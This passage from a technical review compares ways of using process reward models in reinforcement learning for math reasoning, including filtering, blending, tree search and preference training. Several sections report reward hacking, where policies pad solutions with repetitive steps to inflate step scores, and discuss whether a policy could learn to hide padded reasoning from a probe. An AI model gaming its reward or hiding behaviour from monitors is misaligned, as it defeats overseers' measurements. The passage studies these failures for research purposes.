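The cleanest comparison of filtering and rewarding holds the policy, the problems and the PRM fixed, and changes only how the step scores are used. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison with three starting models: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They took training problems from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers, and scored the steps with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

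The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. PROF-POS uses the step scores only to choose among correct rollouts, while PROF-BOTH also uses them to choose among incorrect ones.

| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | Blending | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
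| Llama 3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

On all three models, blending did worse than ignoring the step scores, and PROF-POS did better. PROF-BOTH had the best result on the 7B model but scored below GRPO on Llama. The PRM was trained on Qwen-style solutions, so its scores for Llama's failed attempts may have been too unreliable to rank them.

Some of these gaps are uncertain because two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, yet each counts for a fifth of the average. On the 7B model, blending stayed within half a point of GRPO on the three larger benchmarks but lost 5.4 and 6.4 points on the two small ones. PROF-BOTH gained between 1.5 and 2.3 points on the larger benchmarks, gained 6.5 on AMC and lost 3.1 on AIME. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs. The evidence against blending is much stronger on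 Llama, where it scored lower than GRPO on every benchmark, with 37.2% against 50.5% on Math500. (Going by its five benchmark scores, the 7B average for PROF-POS should be 50.4.)

### How much of the gain comes from the step scores

PROF sampled twice as many responses as GRPO in those runs, and extra samples help even without a PRM. Ye and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the 7B model in which both methods sampled 16 responses, with GRPO training on all 16 and PROF on eight. By their formula, GRPO used 64 units of compute per prompt and PROF used 56, including the PRM's work. At the same total compute, PROF still scored almost two points higher.

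The advantage was largest on test problems that the untrained model had never solved. The researchers credit the PRM, since hard problems need longer solutions with more steps that can go wrong. This cannot fully explain the advantage, because PROF seldom removes correct rollouts on hard training prompts, as noted earlier.

A version that balanced correct and incorrect answers but dropped rollouts at random did only slightly better than GRPO, so balance alone explains little of the gain. Using step scores only on the correct group worked better than using them only on the incorrect group, so most of the benefit comes from choosing which correct rollouts to keep.

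PROF-trained models also write more steps, so the filter may just have been selecting for step count. Ranking rollouts by number of steps instead of by the PRM gave 47.6%, below plain GRPO. The step count in that run rose and then suddenly dropped.

The test on RAFT++, an online form of rejection sampling that trains only on correct responses, separates the two effects more clearly:

| Method | Average score |
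|---|---|
| RAFT++, four samples per prompt | 35.27 |
| RAFT++, eight samples per prompt | 37.75 |
| RAFT++ with PROF, keeping four of eight | 39.29 |

Doubling the samples accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points, and the filter for the other 1.5. The scores do not measure how the filter affects the variety of responses, which matters more here than in GRPO. When Xiong and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, learning from correct samples alone lowered entropy quickly, and GRPO later overtook it. Rejection sampling only raises the probability of responses the policy has already produced. GRPO also lowers the probability of failures, which frees some probability for responses the policy has not yet produced. Filtering out some of the correct responses could narrow the policy further.

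A weaker PRM did little harm. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer from another developer, PROF-POS averaged 51.0% and PROF-BOTH 50.5%, both above GRPO's 49.9%. Blending scored 47.5% with the weak PRM and 47.3% with the strong one, although Ye and colleagues write that it got worse with the weak one. The quality of the PRM evidently had little to do with blending's poor results on this model.

### Whether the reasoning improved

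A filter that removes correct answers reached through flawed reasoning should improve the reasoning as well as the answers. In the audit after training, mentioned in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of GRPO's correct responses and 6% of PROF's. This judge is at least from a different model family than the PRM.

A gap of two percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 1,300 responses from each model. The judge's errors also affect the comparison. If the judge caught every real flaw but wrongly flagged 4% of sound responses, the true rates would be about 4.2% and 2.1%, so PROF would have halved the flaws instead of cutting them by a quarter. If the judge missed flaws more often in one model's style of writing than in the other's, the gap could be an artefact.

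The audit may partly measure style, because its prompt lists "skipping or jumping over intermediate steps" as a flaw, alongside guessing, false logic and bad arithmetic. PROF-trained models write more steps, while in the paper's examples the GRPO model tends to leave steps out. Some of the improvement could therefore come from fuller explanations, which still help readers, rather than from fewer mistakes.

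An audit by a model works best for comparing two policies on the same problems, with the model's errors measured on a sample that people have checked. It is much less reliable for estimating how often either policy reasons badly.

Ye and colleagues also estimated Monte Carlo step values, using eight continuations from each step, for test problems that both models had answered correctly. PROF's steps had higher values on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% on Math500 and as much as 37.4% on Minerva Math. Step values can be higher because a solution is sounder or because it reveals the answer earlier.

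### How blending failed

In the 7B model's training curves, entropy under blending fell quickly towards zero while responses kept getting longer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised its average step score. Under PROF, entropy fell only slightly faster than under GRPO, and responses lengthened slowly.

Padding a solution can raise the blended reward because the reward uses the mean step score. A solution with four steps that score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.74. Adding six harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises the mean to 0.87 without fixing the error. At a blending factor of 0.8, that adds about 0.1 to the reward.

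The way GRPO normalises rewards can make this much worse. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, so plain GRPO would give each an advantage of zero, and their mean step scores are 0.97, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. Under blending, GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, and the advantages become −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two wrong and two correct responses would get the same advantages under plain GRPO, but here the PRM scores differ by only 0.02.

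Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong become common as the policy improves. With four samples, they make up 12.5% of groups when the policy succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds 90% of the time. In these groups, blending trains on the PRM alone, so when every answer is wrong, it rewards the wrong answers that the PRM scores highest. At the Llama model's starting accuracy of 11.6%, about 61% of groups of four would contain no correct answer, which may help explain why blending hurt that model most.

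PROF avoids this because it computes advantages from outcomes only. It also penalises correct rollouts with 30 or more steps, and Ye and colleagues describe no such penalty for blending. The two methods therefore differ both in how they use step scores and in whether they penalise long rollouts, and blending might have done better with a length penalty.

### Step rewards that worked

Several groups have trained successfully on step rewards, which rules out the simple conclusion that PRM scores must never enter the reward.

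PRIME is a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, that keeps updating the scorer as the policy changes. It needs no step labels. The scorer is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token $y_t$ compares its probability with the one from a fixed reference model:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t|y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|y_{<t})}.$$

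At the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a token gets a reward of about 0.035 if the scorer gives it twice the probability that the reference model does. In each batch, the trainer adjusts the scorer so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the answer is correct, and a token's reward is positive if it raises that prediction. The scorer starts as a copy of the reference model, so every reward is zero at first.

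The trainer then adds the token rewards to the outcome reward. After 240 training steps from a fine-tuned 7B Qwen model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The published average for the same training on outcomes alone is 36.9%, but the seven scores for that run average 38.1%, so the gain is about three points rather than four. PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer by the paper's timings, so PRIME still reached that reward in about half the time. In an 800-step run, Cui and colleagues report a lead of 3.7 points.

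They also tested a scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling right responses from wrong ones started high and fell steadily during training. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose, and the policy did better too. This is direct evidence that a fixed scorer becomes less accurate as the policy changes. However, the frozen scorer was also used as a reward, so training favored responses that it wrongly scored highly. A frozen scorer used as a filter might lose accuracy more slowly.

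PRIME continually updates its scorer to keep it from becoming outdated. But the scorer learns only from final answers, so it will give good step rewards to a flawed method that reliably reaches the right answer, a problem the accuracy figures do not capture.

PURE, by Cheng and colleagues, bases a step's value on the lowest step reward instead of the usual sum of the rewards that follow it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when rewards are summed, errors in the PRM add up and the model can exploit steps that score too highly. For steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding three steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 4.7 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so padding doesn't increase the value under PURE.

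Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, object that the minimum throws away information about the good steps. Their method splits a response into segments at points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, and a PRM scores each segment. Every token in a segment with score $r$ then gets the advantage

$$\frac{r-0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R}),$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\bar{R}$ is its average over the group, and 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the group with five correct rollouts and three incorrect ones, a correct rollout's segment gets +2.13 if it scores 0.9 and −0.29 if it scores 0.2. PRPO can therefore discourage a bad step inside a correct solution, where PROF has to keep or drop the whole thing. In an incorrect rollout, the same scores give +0.13 and −2.29.

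Without the outcome term, training collapsed. Responses shrank to meaningless strings, whereas Ye and colleagues saw them grow uncontrollably. Ding and colleagues suggest that early steps with below-average scores make the policy less likely to continue to the good steps after them, although they call their proof incomplete. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from each batch, instead of fixing them at 0.5 and 0.289, also made training fail, with accuracy rising at first and then dropping to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. Splitting responses into equal lengths gave 29.8% on a 500-problem MATH test and splitting them at random gave 2.4%, compared with 64.4% for the full method on the 1.5B model.

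Ding and colleagues also tested simple blending, and there it helped. So did Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, who blended step scores into GRPO with two different PRMs. The results below are all for 7B policies:

| Use of step rewards | Test | Outcome only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending, Ye and colleagues | five benchmarks | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| Blending, Ding and colleagues | MATH | 69.8 | 71.0 |
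| PURE, run by Ding and colleagues | MATH | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | MATH | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Blending with a Qwen PRM, Zou and colleagues | MATH | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| Blending with ReasonFlux-PRM | MATH | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| PRIME | seven benchmarks | 38.1 | 41.0 |

The three middle results from Ding and colleagues are too close to rank, since one percentage point on this 500-problem test is five problems. Their baseline was also weak. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, GRPO reached 81.6% on the same test from the same starting model, almost ten points above Ding and colleagues' best score. Ding and colleagues used a smaller training set and allowed responses half as long, which may have left more room for step rewards to help.

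Most of these experiments use the same fixed Qwen PRM, so a fixed scorer cannot explain why some failed and others succeeded. A limit on length is a better candidate. Ding and colleagues penalised responses above 1,024 tokens in every run except PURE, which uses the minimum step score and so gives padding no reward. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, also got good results from a fixed PRM with a reward that shrinks as the number of steps grows. At equal step quality, their formula rewards a 20-step solution about 35% less than a five-step one. They attribute the method's stability to an attention mechanism that emphasises critical steps, but the length term seems a likelier cause. The formula actually gives more weight to early steps and high-scoring ones, so a low-scoring error counts for less than it would in a plain mean.

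Normalisation probably also matters. PRIME subtracts the average of the other rollouts without dividing by a standard deviation, and it drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, so small differences in step score are not magnified in uniform groups. When Cui and colleagues combined PRIME with GRPO's normalisation, its gain was smaller, at 1.7 points. PRPO's fixed mean and standard deviation have a similar effect to PRIME's approach. But Zou and colleagues divided by the standard deviation and still saw an improvement, so normalisation is not a complete explanation either.

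A policy can also become more accurate while its solutions become less varied. On the 7B model, Ding and colleagues counted how many AIME 2024 problems the policy solved at least once in 8 to 128 attempts. Averaged over five settings, plain GRPO solved 53% and blending only 38%, even though blending had done better on MATH. PURE solved 57%. PRPO solved 57% when it started from plain outcome rewards and 59% when it started from blended ones. These figures are rough because there are only 30 problems, but they are consistent with the entropy collapse that Ye and colleagues observed under blending.

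### Choosing data for imitation

A PRM can also be used to select training data once, before any reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues took 59,000 reasoning traces generated by Google's Gemini, scored them with several PRMs, and fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on the 1,000 highest-scoring traces from each PRM.

| Who chose the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
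| Nobody (random) | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| People | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The Math-Shepherd PRM selected worse data than random selection did on all four tests. Each AIME figure is based on only a few problems, but on MATH and GPQA, better PRMs consistently selected better data. The existing PRMs still selected worse data than people did.

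Zou and colleagues attribute this to the format of the data. The older PRMs learned from tidy final solutions, whereas the traces contain long passages in which the model tries an idea, abandons it and returns to an earlier one. The 72B Qwen PRM selected slightly better when it scored only the final write-up. The same problem would affect a filter in reinforcement learning if the policy reasons at length before answering.

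They trained their own PRM on traces of this kind. Its training labels combine a language model's judgement of each step with measures of how well the step fits its neighbours and the final response. A further label for the whole trace records whether another model can solve the problem by following the same strategy. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 6.7% with a weight of 0.1 on the whole-trace score and 33.3% with a weight of 1, so the success is not evidence for step scores alone. The headline row also mixes two settings, since the best AIME 2024 result came from a weight of 0.8 and the best MATH result from a weight of 1.

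A 7B PRM with suitable training data thus beat a PRM ten times its size that scores very well on ProcessBench. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues more generally that developers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on the policy they help train.

In on-policy distillation, Yang and colleagues mask the segments of a student's response where the teacher's feedback conflicts with measured progress, as described earlier. With a 1.5B student and a teacher of the same size, masking 30% of segments raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 32.55% to 35.06%.

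All of that gain came from two AIME tests. Each test has 30 problems, with four responses per problem, so the gain amounts to nine more correct responses out of 240. On the much larger OlympiadBench, accuracy was 46.86% both with and without masking. For a second pair of models, the average gain was only 0.4 points, although the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose by 2.5 points.

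With masking at 50%, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 19.17%, compared with 28.33% for ordinary distillation. It fell to 17.5% without the step that merges neighbouring segments to reduce noise in the progress estimates. Filtering by progress can therefore be worse than not filtering when the estimates are noisy or too much is masked.

### A filter that reads internal activations

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) filters for a different fault. Reasoning models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, and the paper calls this extra text "reasoning theater". To label it, Parekh and Goyal interrupted a model at each step and asked for an immediate answer. They counted every step after the first correct answer as theater.

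They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict these labels. Their method, ProFIL, uses the probe during GRPO. A frozen copy of the starting model processes each rollout, the probe scores the rollout's steps, and a rollout whose average score is too high gets zero reward and zero advantage.

This differs slightly from a pure filter because the zeros still count in the group's average. Suppose five of eight rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the probe rejects two of the five. The three remaining successes get an advantage of +1.29 and the failures get −0.77. If the trainer had removed the two rejected rollouts before normalising, the values would have been +1 and −1.

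On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the share of responses that the probe classified as theater fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A plain length penalty raised it to 37.4%, so shortening responses is not enough to remove theater. The best accuracy during training rose from 30% to 37%, but at the end of training the filtered model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, four fewer than the unfiltered model, which solved 21.4%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

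### Does filtering avoid reward hacking?

A filter removes only part of the pressure to exploit the scorer, because it still decides which successes the policy learns from. In some groups that pressure is even stronger than under blending. The earlier example had five correct rollouts, with mean step scores from 0.35 to 0.92, and three incorrect ones. Under blending with a factor of 0.8, the highest-scoring correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.00 and the lowest gets +0.57. Under PROF, the highest gets +1 and the lowest gets nothing because the filter drops it, so the step score makes more than twice as much difference. The pressure to score higher also remains when every score is high, because the filter ranks the rollouts and would still keep only the top two if all five scored above 0.95.

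PROF has other protections. It gets no training signal from groups in which every outcome is the same, never reinforces a wrong answer for having good step scores, and caps the number of steps. These limits explain why a filter can be safer overall even though it distinguishes more sharply among correct answers. But PROF can still reinforce a correct answer with flawed reasoning if the PRM scores that reasoning highly, which may be why accuracy eventually fell when Ye and colleagues had PROF choose from more samples.

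A direct test would compare the scorer with an independent judge before and after training. If the policy were exploiting the scorer, its scores would improve much more than the judge's. Parekh and Goyal report figures for this comparison on LiveCodeBench. The probe classified 73% of the unfiltered model's responses as free of theater, and 92% of the filtered model's. GPT-4.1, which was not given the probe's scores, classified 49% and 73% as free of theater. The gap between the probe and GPT-4.1 was 24 points without the filter and 19 with it, which gives no sign of exploitation.

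A second judge gave less favourable results. Shown pairs of responses in random order, it found the unfiltered model's response more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs, which is close to chance, and in 71% of grade-school mathematics pairs. Because policies can learn to hide a behaviour from the scorer that penalises it, Parekh and Goyal also checked whether the probe could still separate new examples of theater from other responses after training, and found that it did so perfectly. More generally, training pressure on written reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

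## Round-by-round studies in mathematics

Some studies rebuild the training set in separate rounds and report results after each one, which shows how the policy and its data change. Many of these studies also use the step scorer to guide a search at test time, so their headline figures can reflect the search as well as the trained policy. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained policy scored 78.4%. The other 11.6 points came from searching for 64 solutions to each problem and using the scorer to choose one.

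### Tree search in rStar-Math

Guan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to build many solutions that share steps, rather than sampling each one from start to finish, as is usual. The math problem is the root of the tree, each other node is a step, and a path from the root to a final answer is a solution.

At each node the policy proposes several next steps, each written as Python code with the explanation in a comment. The software runs the new code together with the code of all earlier steps and discards any candidate that fails to run. This removes broken calculations, but code that implements a bad idea can still run.

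The search then continues from the step with the highest value of

$$Q(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the step's average result so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the step before it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$ and the previous step has had five visits. A step with four visits and an average of 0.5 gets 1.13, while a step with one visit and an average of 0 gets 1.27, so the search tries the less explored one next.

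When a path reaches a final answer, every step on it gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. A step's $Q$ is its total points divided by its number of visits. A step with 12 right answers in 16 visits has a $Q$ of 0.5, which corresponds to a Monte Carlo step value of 0.75. But the search directs later visits towards promising branches, so $Q$ tends to be higher than an estimate from independent continuations.

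For each problem, the trainer keeps the two solutions with the highest average $Q$ among those that reach the correct answer, and fine-tunes the policy on them. The trainer uses the step values only to select data.

The same trees supply training data for the scorer, which the researchers call a process preference model. They argue that $Q$ is too noisy to rank two good steps but can separate good steps from bad ones. At each point in a solution, they take the two candidates with the highest $Q$ that lead to right answers and the two with the lowest $Q$ that lead to wrong ones. All four follow the same earlier steps. The final step is an exception, because identical reasoning rarely ends in two different answers, so there the researchers pair whole solutions. For each pair, the loss is

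$$-\log\sigma(r_+ - r_-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the model's scores for the better and the worse step, each between −1 and 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.31. Training therefore depends on which step is better and ignores the exact values of $Q$. A scorer that learned to predict $Q$ itself did almost as well in the final search, with 88.2% on MATH against 89.4%.

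### What changed in each round

The researchers ran four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers, some of them written by GPT-4:

1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, generated the first dataset, with eight search passes per problem.
2. The newly trained 7-billion-parameter policy took over, with 16 passes per problem. The extra passes made the step values reliable enough to train a useful scorer.
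3. That scorer began to guide the search by giving each new step a starting value.
4. Problems that remained unsolved after 16 passes got 64 more, and 128 if necessary, along with fresh searches from different random seeds.

In the table, the two columns under "solved" give the share of training problems with at least one correct solution. The other columns give accuracy on MATH. "New scorer only" keeps the policy from round 1 and replaces the scorer. Both search columns use eight solutions per problem.

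| Round | All problems solved | Olympiad-level solved | Policy alone | Search, new scorer only | Search, new policy and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 58.8 | | |
| 1 | 60.2 | 21.0 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 62.2 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 87.0 | 89.4 |

More than half of the policy's own gain came in round 1, when it was learning from a much larger model. The next three rounds, which used self-generated data, added 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6 points. On GSM8K, the policy's score fell from 91.6% to 88.4% in round 1 and was still only 89.7% after round 4.

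The share of problems solved depends on the search as well as the policy. Between rounds 1 and 2, the number of passes doubled and the share of Olympiad-level problems solved rose from 21% to 56%, even though a far smaller model wrote the solutions in round 2. The share of MATH-level problems solved stayed at 67% in round 2, then rose to 89% in round 3, when the scorer began to guide the search.

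Longer searches also produce more solutions that reach the reference answer through flawed reasoning. If this happens in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one such solution is 15% in 16 attempts and 72% in 128. Round 4 may therefore have added some problems with flawed solutions. Ranking by step value does little to remove them when only one solution has passed the answer check.

Accuracy with search depends mostly on the scorer. Replacing the round 1 scorer with the round 4 scorer raised accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, and replacing the policy as well added only 2.4 points.

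### ReST-MCTS and AlphaMath

An earlier method, by Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, also retrains the policy and the scorer after each round of tree search. Its step values combine correctness with progress. A step counts as correct if at least one path through it reaches the known answer, much like a hard Monte Carlo label. The value of a partial solution starts at 0, and step $k$ changes it to

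$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} \pm \frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1},\ 0\right),$$

with a plus for a correct step and a minus for an incorrect one. Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach a right answer, and it stays unchanged after an incorrect step. In a correct four-step solution the value rises from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is wrong, the value drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

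The scorer learns to predict these values and guides the next search. Its step scores affect the training data only by steering what the policy writes. The trainer selects finished solutions by their final answer, so it keeps solutions with flawed reasoning if they reach the right answer.

The researchers compared two rounds of this method with two others. ReST-EM samples whole solutions without a search and keeps the correct ones, while in Self-Rewarding the policy judges its own solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH after the first and second rounds:

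| Starting model | Start | ReST-EM | Self-Rewarding | ReST-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 20.8 | 30.8, then 33.5 | 30.3, then 33.9 | 31.4, then 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on mathematics | 29.3 | 23.8, then 23.9 | 25.7, then 23.9 | 31.1, then 24.4 |
| SciGLM, 6B | 25.2 | 22.7, then 25.9 | 22.5, then 23.9 | 24.9, then 23.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three models keep improving under ReST-MCTS. That holds for the average of MATH and two other tests, but on MATH itself two of the three models ended below their starting point. The other two tests have only about 200 and 150 questions. Llama's average after two rounds was 29.0%, the same as the untrained model's when its prompt included a few worked examples. (The published first-round average for ReST-EM on Llama, 17.22%, should be 26.2% going by its three test scores.)

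In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar system for three rounds and stopped when the improvement between rounds became small. The policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 33.2%, with two worked examples in the prompt, to 53.6% without any. Guiding the policy with the scorer raised accuracy to 66.3%. Each round used 57,000 to 59,000 correct solutions, picked at random from the search trees, so the later gains did not come from larger datasets.

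On test problems, however, the AlphaMath scorer gave most of the policy's wrong solutions values near −1 but missed a second cluster, which got values near +1. The odds rule described earlier fails in this situation.

### Answer checks and step scores in preference training

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, did without tree search. They used Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from preference pairs like those described earlier. For a preferred response $a_+$ and a rejected response $a_-$, the loss is

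$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_+|x)}{\pi_0(a_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_-|x)}{\pi_0(a_-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference policy and $\beta$ is a constant. Step scores help to choose the pair but do not appear in the loss, so they act as a filter.

One study sampled eight responses to each MATH training problem and compared four ways of choosing preference pairs in a single round. The first used an answer check to pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The second paired the responses with the highest and lowest scores from an outcome reward model, regardless of whether their answers were correct. The third did the same with a PRM, scoring each response by its weakest step. The fourth added "offset" pairs, in which the rejected response has a wrong answer but a high PRM score.

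In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the offset rule would pair the correct rollout that scored 0.92 with the incorrect one that scored 0.70. PROF-BOTH drops that incorrect rollout, but Tu and colleagues include responses like it to stop the policy from exploiting the PRM.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

| How the pairs were chosen | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
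|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer check | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 62.2 | 54.1 | 25.4 |
| PRM | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| PRM with offset pairs | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

The choice of rule made a difference of less than two points on any model, but whether training worked at all depended on the starting model. Tu and colleagues suggest that Llama gained so little because it rarely checks or revises its own work.

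They then trained the 7B Qwen model for three rounds on pairs chosen by a PRM. After each round, the larger model DeepSeek-V3 labelled the current policy's responses, and the researchers retrained the PRM on the labelled responses. In the table, "majority" means the most common answer among 64 samples. The PRM column gives a weighted ProcessBench score, which is not comparable with the F1 scores given earlier.

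| Round | One answer, four tests | Majority, four tests | One answer, MATH | Majority, MATH | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.7 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| 1 | 62.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 |

Single answers kept improving, but majority votes barely did after the first round. On three of the four tests, the majority vote was slightly less accurate after round 3 than after round 1, and only the Minerva test improved. This pattern fits sharpening, in which later rounds mostly teach the policy to give on its first try the answer it already gave most often.

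The PRM's rising average hides a weakness on hard problems. Tu and colleagues list separate scores for faulty and sound solutions and label them F1, but they look like plain accuracies. No scorer could get F1 scores of 37.1 on one group and 97.9 on the other when the groups are about the same size. If they are accuracies, the share of faulty GSM8K solutions the PRM caught rose from 37% to 73%. On Omni-MATH, it caught 91% of faulty solutions, up from 88%, but passed only 52% of sound ones, down from 62%. As a filter, it would have discarded more sound solutions to Olympiad problems after each update.

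### Training the scorer on the policy's own continuations

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels steps during its rounds without using a larger model. The current scorer rates every step of a solution, and the step with the largest drop from the previous score is treated as the probable first error. If the scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, that is the third step. The policy then writes continuations from just before and just after this step, and their final answers are used to confirm or correct the label. This took between a third and a half of the computation needed to check every step.

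The retrained scorer averages the step scores of each sampled solution, and the policy trains on pairs whose averages are far enough apart. The researchers trained three small models on GSM8K problems and also tested them on MATH:

| Model | GSM8K, rounds 1 to 3 | MATH, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 37.0, 38.1, 41.6 | 30.0, 31.5, 31.7 |
| Llama 1B | 29.4, 32.6, 34.2 | 5.5, 5.9, 5.5 |
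| Gemma 2B | 46.1, 48.1, 49.7 | 24.0, 24.4, 24.2 |

Accuracy on GSM8K was still rising in round 3. The training set also grew, from 25,600 examples in round 1 to 58,300 in round 3 for Qwen and by more for the other two models, so the better scorer may not explain all of the gain. Almost none of the later improvement carried over to the harder problems in MATH. On GSM8K, GRPO beat SAPO with Qwen (46.2% against 41.6%) but did worse with the other two models.

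For comparison, the researchers retrained a scorer each round on final answers alone. Its accuracy at judging steps tended to peak and then decline, while the SAPO scorer's improved over the rounds.

### Accuracy and variety

A policy can answer more problems correctly on the first try while the range of solutions it can produce shrinks. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by imitation, by preference pairs, or by alternating the two. They selected the data only by checking answers, so the results are a baseline for loops without step scores. First-try accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds.

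To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers collected the test problems that a later version of a Mistral model solved on the first try but the first fine-tuned version did not. They gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each problem. It solved nearly all of them, so later rounds had mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The test overstates what the first version could do, because it counts flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck. One of the benchmarks is multiple choice with five options, so random guessing would find the right answer within 16 tries 97% of the time.

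Variety fell in every form measured, among both correct and incorrect responses: wording, meaning, and the share of distinct equations in mathematical solutions. When models were trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, imitation and the alternating method lowered accuracy. Preference pairs raised it, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

Later the same year, *B-STaR* tested whether a PRM changes this pattern. Its researchers trained a Mistral 7B model for nine rounds, once with the answer check alone and once with a PRM added, and kept the PRM fixed throughout. With the answer check alone, the share of distinct equations fell sharply, much as Wu and colleagues had found. With the PRM it held up. In the table, "32 tries" is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts:

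| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 32 tries | GSM8K, one try | GSM8K, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| Answer check | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
| Answer check and PRM | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 91.4 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 93.6 |

On MATH, adding the PRM barely changed first-try accuracy, but it more than reversed the loss in accuracy over 32 tries. The researchers argue that filtering by answers leads to uniform solutions, while the PRM preserves variety by favouring high-quality ones.

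Their selection formula suggests another explanation. It gives a response 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, adds the PRM's lowest step score on a scale from −1 to 1, and keeps the response if the total is above 0. A correct response therefore passes unless its lowest step score is −1, while an incorrect response passes if its lowest step score is above 0. As a result, the PRM removes practically no correct solutions and mainly adds wrong ones whose steps it scores above 0. Some of the extra variety may come from these wrong solutions, and the experiment provides little evidence about using a PRM to remove responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

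### Why the gains slow down

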